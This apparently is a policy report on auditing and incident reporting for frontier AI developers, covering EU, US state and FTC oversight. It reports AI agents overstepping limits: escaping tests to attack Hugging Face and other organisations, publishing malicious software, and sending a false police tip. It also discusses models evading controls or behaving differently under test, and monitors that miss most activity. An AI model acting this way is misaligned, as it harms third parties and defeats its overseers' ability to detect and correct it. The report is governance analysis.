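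The office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting these powers, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some questions concerned copyright and training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

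It is slightly unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq, however, describes the requests to model providers as legally binding. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had said beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August (Agence Europe). Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

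On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, how many were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

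Her last remark matters because a company can't withhold an incident it hasn't noticed. When the Commission hears of such an incident from the press, the company will look secretive even if it has reported everything it knows.

The companies' duty to send the Commission these reports is also debatable. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during a test but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). OpenAI reported an incident even though the Act may not have required it to (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Whether that report was a voluntary disclosure or ordinary compliance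 depends on which reading of the Act is right.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission's AI Office has limited staff for such work. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began.

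The AI Office has also not yet decided how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be. In June it was still asking experts for their views, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Until it decides, two developers could both say that outsiders had tested their models, even if those outsiders differed considerably in independence and qualifications.

### Three states with one template

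California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under each law, a large developer must publish a report on each new model and a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to state officials and send them summaries of its risk assessments.

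California's law, SB 53, came first, in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that count:

- someone tampers with a model without permission and causes serious harm;
- a catastrophic risk comes about;
- the developer loses control of a model, leading to injury or major property damage;
- a model deliberately evades the developer's safeguards.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state exempts the reports from public records requests. The state's emergency office must begin publishing an anonymous yearly summary by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Like NASA's pilot reporting system, the law provides for removing names, but unlike that system, it requires developers to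 report and lets the attorney general penalise those that break the law.

California legislators also considered rules for auditors. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to undergo an audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The second trigger means a developer can't postpone the deadline indefinitely by investigating slowly. Morrison Foerster's *New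 York Amends the RAISE Act* says the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model.

DIGIT, the office that receives the reports, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It will publish a yearly report, and the public can also report suspected incidents to it. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 200 times New York's higher figure.

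New York almost required audits too. The bill the governor first signed included yearly audits by independent third parties, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but legislators then amended it. Cooley (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California now requires such audits.

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's AI safety law, SB 315, and whether their internal controls are adequate. The governor signed the law on 7 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. A company that becomes a large developer later gets at least 90 days before the duty applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a software vendor, says in its summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest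 in the developer. Carahsoft also says the developer must send the audit to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, a developer could pass by following a weak one.

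The states' requirements overlap almost entirely in reporting. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its agents has caused a critical safety incident. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 19 January. If the incident also affects the EU market, it probably owes the AI Office a report as well. If anyone's life is in danger, it must alert the police or another public safety body within 24 hours and still file the New York report. Filling in four forms is a small burden for a company this size. Deciding what to say on Thursday is harder, because engineers may still be working out what happened and three other authorities could later compare that statement with the reports they received.

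Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could save developers from repeating themselves, but they would also have to consider how every state on the platform might use what they wrote.

### Promises and voluntary tests

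On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls self-regulatory. News of a federal investigation came the next day. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

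Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice things that never appear in a report, just as a bank examiner might overhear a worried loan officer. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually also end their access.

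The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with developers. In September the British institute published results from pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with the company's protections against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web (2026). An outsider can't easily run such a test on a finished product, so the institute depends on developers' cooperation. It therefore has a reason to keep their goodwill, and they have some control over what it sees.

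### The American investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly also wants testimony from the companies' top executives.

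The FTC plans to send demands to other organisations later, and NDTV Profit reports that the FTC will examine METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. If the FTC can obtain what a developer showed METR in confidence, developers may show outside evaluators less. However, refusing to cooperate after such an attack would make a developer look worse.

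The companies also face lawsuits. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anything a developer volunteers about an incident could now help the FTC, the Commission or a plaintiff, and only some of these parties have promised to keep it confidential.

### How many audits have taken place

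No developer has yet undergone an independent audit required by state law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires such audits, and the first aren't due until 2028. The EU and the FTC have demanded documents, which counts as an audit in the broad sense. But the Commission was still reading the replies in December, and nothing suggests that it had tested a model itself.

The British and American institutes have tested several models, METR has investigated one attack, and developers routinely pay or invite others to evaluate their models before release. These checks may be more thorough than the Illinois audit will be, but those who carry them out have no general right to insist on them. A developer may lose some goodwill by refusing an institute's request, but it is not breaking the law, as a firm would be if it refused a tax inspector.

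Frontier developers have not faced repeated audits like those of factories or taxpayers. They have received overlapping requests, but only in the past few months.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Several developers nevertheless disclosed serious incidents during the year. The Hugging Face attack is the only incident for which it is clear when the company learned of it. For the others, the table gives the date of the incident, where there is one.

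| Event | When it happened or the company knew | When the company told those affected or the public | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | June | 10 September, to the Australian government | The public disclosures of July and August |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | By the end of July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
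| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | Hugging Face's announcement two weeks earlier |
| An incident involving Meta's AI | – | 5 August | The July disclosures; EU enforcement powers began on 2 August |
| An incident involving Google's AI | – | September | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI's models probed American government websites | Summer | Late September | The EU's first requests for information |

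The Hugging Face attack is the best documented. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when several hundred agents left the test environment and broke into the platform. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026). The attack was already public, but OpenAI could have stayed silent about who was responsible, and others might not have been able to prove it for some time.

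The Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure covered tests going back to April, and that one of its models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's were supposed to hack only practice targets.

The Australian government heard of the Medicare access at least 72 days after it happened, and up to 101 days after if it happened at the start of June. Part of that delay may be the time OpenAI took to notice the access, so it may not be comparable with New York's 72-hour deadline, which will run from when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took seven days from the end of the attack to trace it to its agents, and then at most 11 to tell the public. Only the second interval is evidence of how willing OpenAI was to disclose.

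In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had seen only public information and hadn't compromised any systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible could have argued that these interactions weren't worth reporting, as Boeing did about its warning light.

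Further cases followed in October. Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and that one had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The police presumably received the tip before Anthropic could decide whether to tell them, so this incident is also weak evidence about the company's candour.

The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents because it judged the documents the companies had already released to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The companies may have withheld something, or they may have written the documents for the public, who don't need the server logs an investigator would want.

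### Why these cases can't show what audits do to candour

Most of the incidents happened before the checks that might have affected their disclosure. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, and the FTC didn't confirm its investigation until the end of September. OpenAI and Anthropic may have expected both when they disclosed incidents in July, but they may equally have feared lawsuits, leaks by employees or embarrassment if another victim spoke first.

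There is also no comparison group. All the large American developers were subject to California's law throughout 2026, and the AI Office questioned them at about the same time. Anthropic disclosed its incidents without a press report forcing it to, whereas Google confirmed one after journalists had written about it. Anthropic may be more open, or journalists may just have found out about Google first. The pattern of audits does not differ between the two companies.

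The public list leaves out any incident that a company concealed or never noticed, so nobody can calculate what share of incidents the companies disclosed. It also leaves out anything they told California in confidence. A developer that said nothing publicly until September might have filed a report with the state's emergency office in July.

New incidents won't soon show whether repeated audits reduce disclosure and cooperation, because the New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on the same day, while the EU and FTC inquiries continue and the models become more capable. If developers report twice as many incidents in 2027, the cause could be the shorter deadlines, the threat of penalties, better monitoring or more escapes. The annual summaries from California and New York will provide official counts, but only of incidents that developers or members of the public reported.

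## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

AI developers have almost no audit history, so predictions about them have to rely on evidence from factories, taxpayers and airlines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear regulation and finds that writers on domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes more cautiously that no other industry provides a complete template.

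A finding should carry over if the conditions that produced it also hold for AI developers. British tax audits, for example, had their most lasting effect on reported pensions, which change little from year to year. An audit of an AI model can't have the same lasting effect if the developer replaces the model two months later.

### What only the developer can see

The threat of detection encourages disclosure only if somebody else could find the fault. For AI, this depends largely on where the incident happens. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its platform before OpenAI had traced it. But if a model switches off a safety check on the developer's own computers, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that the company then controls the record, the description of the incident and the timing of any announcement.

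Outsiders can sometimes find out what AI agents have done without the logs. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to show that AI agents had been probing public data services since March 2026, and possibly since November 2025.

Developers also miss incidents themselves. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents spread evenly across its activity, monitors 20% of that activity and notices 90% of the incidents there. It finds 18 incidents, and even if it reports them all, regulators don't hear about the other 82. Regulators would learn more from better monitoring than from efforts to make this developer more open, since it already reports every incident it finds.

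Auditors could look for incidents that the developer missed or hid, but how much they find depends on their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit and gives rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
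| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Gaps between a company's policies and its practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

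In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest. The first auditors will therefore be able to catch careless developers but probably not determined ones.

### Incidents that the law may not cover

A firm can only disclose a violation it recognises. Most disclosures under the EPA's Audit Policy concerned missing paperwork, which is easy to identify. An AI model's behaviour is harder to classify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York shares, mostly requires actual harm. A model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls can count without causing harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside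 a test designed to provoke it. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has already happened, so most near misses fall outside all of these laws.

Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly every incident they studied from 2026 falls outside California's definition, although they leave the legal question to others. If they are right, most reports of such incidents would be voluntary. That would make the reports a good measure of candour, but developers would face no penalty for not reporting. If developers behave as firms did under the Audit Policy, they will readily admit to late forms and say much less about what their models do.

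Regulators also need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as several hundred, one for each agent that took part. A developer could report far fewer incidents the following year just by grouping them differently.

### What a developer risks by disclosing

The finding that punishment discourages disclosure probably carries over to AI developers, which already face a federal investigation and state lawsuits. Prosecutions made mining companies in New South Wales more guarded with inspectors. An AI developer that discloses an incident may face fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigators' findings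 to avoid creating evidence of negligence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that companies may report too little because they fear exposing their intellectual property.

The success of NASA's reporting system for pilots may carry over less well. A pilot who reports her mistake protects herself from suspension. An engineer at an AI company usually has no licence to lose, so the same immunity wouldn't help her. She is more likely to worry about her employer, as American Airlines' pilots did.

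Employees can also make silence risky for the company. Suppose 11 people know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98¹¹ = 20%

If 50 people know, the chance that at least one will speak is 64%. Better legal protection might make each of them more willing to. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. An engineer who reveals that her company released a model without following its own safety policy may have no protection, because the release may have been legal.

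Some employees want more outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its donors include staff at leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But giving money to a campaign is much safer than telling a regulator about an incident, so the donations are weak evidence that these employees would report one.

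### Audits that quickly go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If a developer makes an important change every six weeks, a yearly audit is up to date for at most six weeks of the year. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they arise, and automatically monitoring whatever changes fastest.

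An audit's effect on a company's later honesty should depend on how long the auditor's knowledge stays relevant. If she learns how the company approves its releases, the company will find it harder to misdescribe that process the next year. What she learns about a particular model will be much less useful once the company has replaced it.

Developers can also adapt to audits, as Chilean fish vendors did. They could train a model on an auditor's test questions, and Brundage and colleagues want them to promise not to. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of evaluations that deception can defeat. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI model, however, may perform differently in a test even if nobody at the company intended it to, so the result could mislead the developer as well as the auditor.

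Firms can adapt particularly easily to audits of paperwork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review by keeping good records, even if its safeguards didn't work.

### How far each mechanism carries over

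Only a few companies train frontier models, so they will meet the same officials repeatedly. But the companies and officials have had much less time to build trust than the mine managers and engineering inspectors in New South Wales had.

The small number of developers also makes it hard for auditors to stay independent. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If an audit firm worked only for five frontier developers and earned the same from each, every client would provide 20%.

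It is unclear whether AI engineers will resent audits. If they do, they could hold back without being noticed. But people in the control experiments objected less to control that didn't single them out, and the state laws apply to every large developer, so engineers may object less too.

| Finding from other fields | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold for AI developers? | Verdict |
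|---|---|---|---|
| The threat of detection encourages disclosure | Others can find the fault, and the firm gains by reporting first | Often for incidents on other people's systems, seldom for internal ones; few reports earn a clear discount | Partly |
| Being checked weakens goodwill | Staff can hold back unnoticed and take the check as distrust | They can hold back; nobody has measured how they feel about audits | Unknown |
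| Firms adapt to what auditors check | They can predict the checks, which leave important things out | Yes, and models may also behave differently in tests | Carries over |
| Overlap makes confessing more expensive | Several bodies can punish the same disclosure | Yes | Carries over |
| Auditors relax when others are looking | Several auditors check the same thing | Rarely so far | Unknown |
| Punishing disclosures reduces candour | A report can lead to penalties or lawsuits | Yes | Carries over |
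| Fair, familiar inspectors hear more | The same people meet often enough to build trust | The firms are few, but the relationships are new | Unknown |
| Audits have a lasting effect on honesty | What the auditor learned remains true | Yes for governance, no for most facts about models | Partly |

### A model that exceeds its permission

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent and allows it to use two practice servers. The agent finds a password, logs in to another company's server, reads a file and stops. An engineer notices this in the logs a week later, and 11 people at the developer learn of it. As before, there is a 20% chance that one of them tells an outsider. For simplicity, assume that the regulator finds out if that happens and has no other way to learn of the incident.

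The developer may not have to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, so it probably falls outside the Californian and New York definitions, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover models in testing. But suppose a regulator that discovered the incident could still punish the developer under another law, costing it $10 million in penalties and lost business. If there is only one regulator, staying silent costs the developer $2 million on average. If the regulator charges $1 million for an incident the developer reports first, reporting saves the developer $1 million on average.

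Suppose instead that there are three regulators, each able to impose the same $10 million cost, and that anything one learns reaches the other two. Staying silent would then cost 20% of $30 million, or $6 million. The cost of reporting would depend on how many of the three offer the lower penalty.

| Regulators offering the lower penalty | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
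|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $3 million | $6 million | Report | 10% |
| Two | $12 million | $6 million | Stay silent | 40% |
| One | $21 million | $6 million | Stay silent | 70% |

If all three regulators offer the lower penalty, the developer reports under the same conditions as it would with one regulator. The developer is better off staying silent if even one of them refuses.

The developer might instead be able to report to a confidential scheme run by a body that can't punish it. Suppose there is one regulator again and the report costs $50,000 to prepare. Confidentiality alone gives the developer no financial reason to report, because the regulator could still hear of the incident from an employee. Reporting would cost $2.05 million on average, compared with $2 million for silence. If the scheme also protects the developer from penalties however the regulator finds out, reporting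 costs only $50,000, which is cheaper on average than silence as long as the chance of discovery is above 0.5%.

With three regulators, the scheme's protection might bind only one of them. The developer would still have a 20% chance of paying the other two a total of $20 million, so reporting would cost $4.05 million on average, compared with $6 million for staying silent. But if the report makes those two regulators more likely to find out, reporting would cost as much as staying silent once that chance reaches about 30%.

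A confidential scheme shouldn't let the developer hide the incident from the company whose server the agent entered, since that company may need to change its passwords. The scheme could grant immunity only if the developer warns the company immediately and stops the test.

An incident-reporting system would have difficulty keeping developers anonymous because so few companies train frontier models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative accounts with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. A broad category such as "agent exceeded its permissions" would help hide the developer's identity, but other developers would learn little from it about how to prevent a similar incident.

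### Disagreements about audits and reporting

Brundage and colleagues support independent audits because outsiders can't verify a company's safety claims from public information, and a company has a conflict of interest when it checks itself. They recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI generally and level 2 audits soon for the leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. The Gujarat experiment supports their view that auditor independence matters, but their argument for verification doesn't depend on audits making developers more open.

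Confidential audits might make developers somewhat more open. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers will be less averse to outside reviews that don't threaten their reputation. But the public may never learn about the failures that reviewers find.

People who want one national framework object to meeting similar requirements repeatedly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* shares part of this concern and recommends harmonising transparency rules across jurisdictions and consolidating incident reports to avoid "reporting fatigue". Evidence that fragmented regulation raises companies' overheads also supports the objection. However, American banks reported more bad loans when the stricter of their two examiners visited, and a single regulator would remove the second examiner. In the worked case, the developer's choice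 depends on whether the regulators all apply a lower penalty for disclosures, which they could agree to do without merging. An American framework also wouldn't stop the EU from imposing its own penalties.

Supporters of protected reporting care more about what happens to a developer after it reports. *Beyond Training* favours separating reporting from liability and keeping companies, regulators and accident investigators apart, as aviation does. It argues that without these separations, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites an EU aviation regulation that requires people to report, protects them from punishment and removes names from reports. The regulation shows that legislators can combine these measures, but it doesn't show how many more people report as a result.

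Regulators may not receive reports even when reporting is compulsory. The California report cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting works better when those who report share an interest in dealing with the problem, or have a safe harbour, meaning legal protection if they meet certain conditions. *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses safe harbours for outside researchers who report flaws in good faith. These could also make developers more candid, because a developer has more reason to disclose a flaw that somebody else might find.

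Regulators can protect companies too much, as they did with Southwest Airlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports anonymous voluntary reporting but opposes blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate. Brundage and colleagues also oppose broad protection from liability for companies that submit to shallow audits.

Another objection to audits is that they cost too much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds in its model that audits and fines increase investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which could slow adoption. This objection concerns growth and doesn't imply that audits make developers less candid.

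People who see complaints about "audit burden" as an excuse for weak oversight can point out that developers have an interest in fewer checks. State-mandated audits haven't begun, so fatigue from them can't explain what developers withhold today. Audit fees are also fairly small for the largest companies. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

Lost staff time may be a more serious problem. Only a few engineers may understand a system well enough to answer an auditor's questions, and repeating their answers for another agency leaves them less time to look for incidents. Regulators could find out how serious this is by asking companies to record the hours engineers spend repeating answers.

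### Designing the first audits

The evidence supports some choices about how to run audits much better than it supports any particular number of audits. The best-supported change is to stop having companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois will let each developer hire its own auditor. The state could instead copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning accredited auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having a second team repeat part of their work. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and they called for progress by the end of 2026. Random assignment would be less useful if only two or three firms were qualified.

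Auditors should vary what they test and tell developers that surprise tests will happen, but not when. They should check both that safeguards work and that developers have documented them.

Regulators that want developers to report near misses should agree on one lower penalty and publish its conditions in advance. An official should also confirm that the developer has fixed the problem before any protection becomes final, which the FAA failed to do at Southwest.

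Developers may also refuse auditors access to records. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses without a good reason. Refusal would then count against the developer even if the auditor never learned what the records contained. This wouldn't help with records the auditor doesn't know exist.

Nothing in the evidence yet justifies limiting developers to one audit a year, or auditing them every month.

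### What regulators should record

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether their reporting systems cover near misses and whether they have published records of specific incidents. Such records would help measure candour, but an independent count of incidents is also needed.

An audit could measure separately how many incidents a developer finds and how many of those it reports. Suppose auditors search a random 5% of a developer's activity logs and find 30 incidents. The developer had already found 18 of them and reported 12 of those to the regulator. It found 60% of the incidents and reported 67% of those it found, which means the regulator learned of 40% of the total. If a later audit gives 60%, 90% and 54%, the developer is reporting more of what it finds but is no better at finding incidents. However, with only 18 known incidents, the 67%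 reporting rate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, and the auditors may have missed some incidents too.

To make such comparisons possible, regulators would have to collect the following from the first audits onward:

- the number of test runs and the share of activity that the developer monitors, as well as the number of incidents;
- the dates when each incident began, when the developer noticed it and when it reported it;
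- whether a monitor, an employee or an outsider noticed the incident first;
- near misses, with a fixed rule for deciding when several events count as one;
- every audit or request for information the developer received, from which body, and whether it came with a warning;
- the staff hours spent answering auditors, and how many questions repeated those of another body;
- what happened after each disclosure, including penalties, repairs and any sharing with other agencies.

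Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. If a company announces 10 incidents without saying how many runs it made, the public cannot calculate the rate.

Regulators should start collecting this information in 2027, before the first Illinois audits, to have a baseline. Even then, there are too few developers for a simple experiment. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for extra audits, there would be only 20 possible choices, so even if the audits did nothing, there would be a 5% chance that the three chosen were the most candid. The regulator would learn more by auditing every developer and randomly choosing which months of logs and which teams to examine, although auditing one team might change how neighbouring teams behave.
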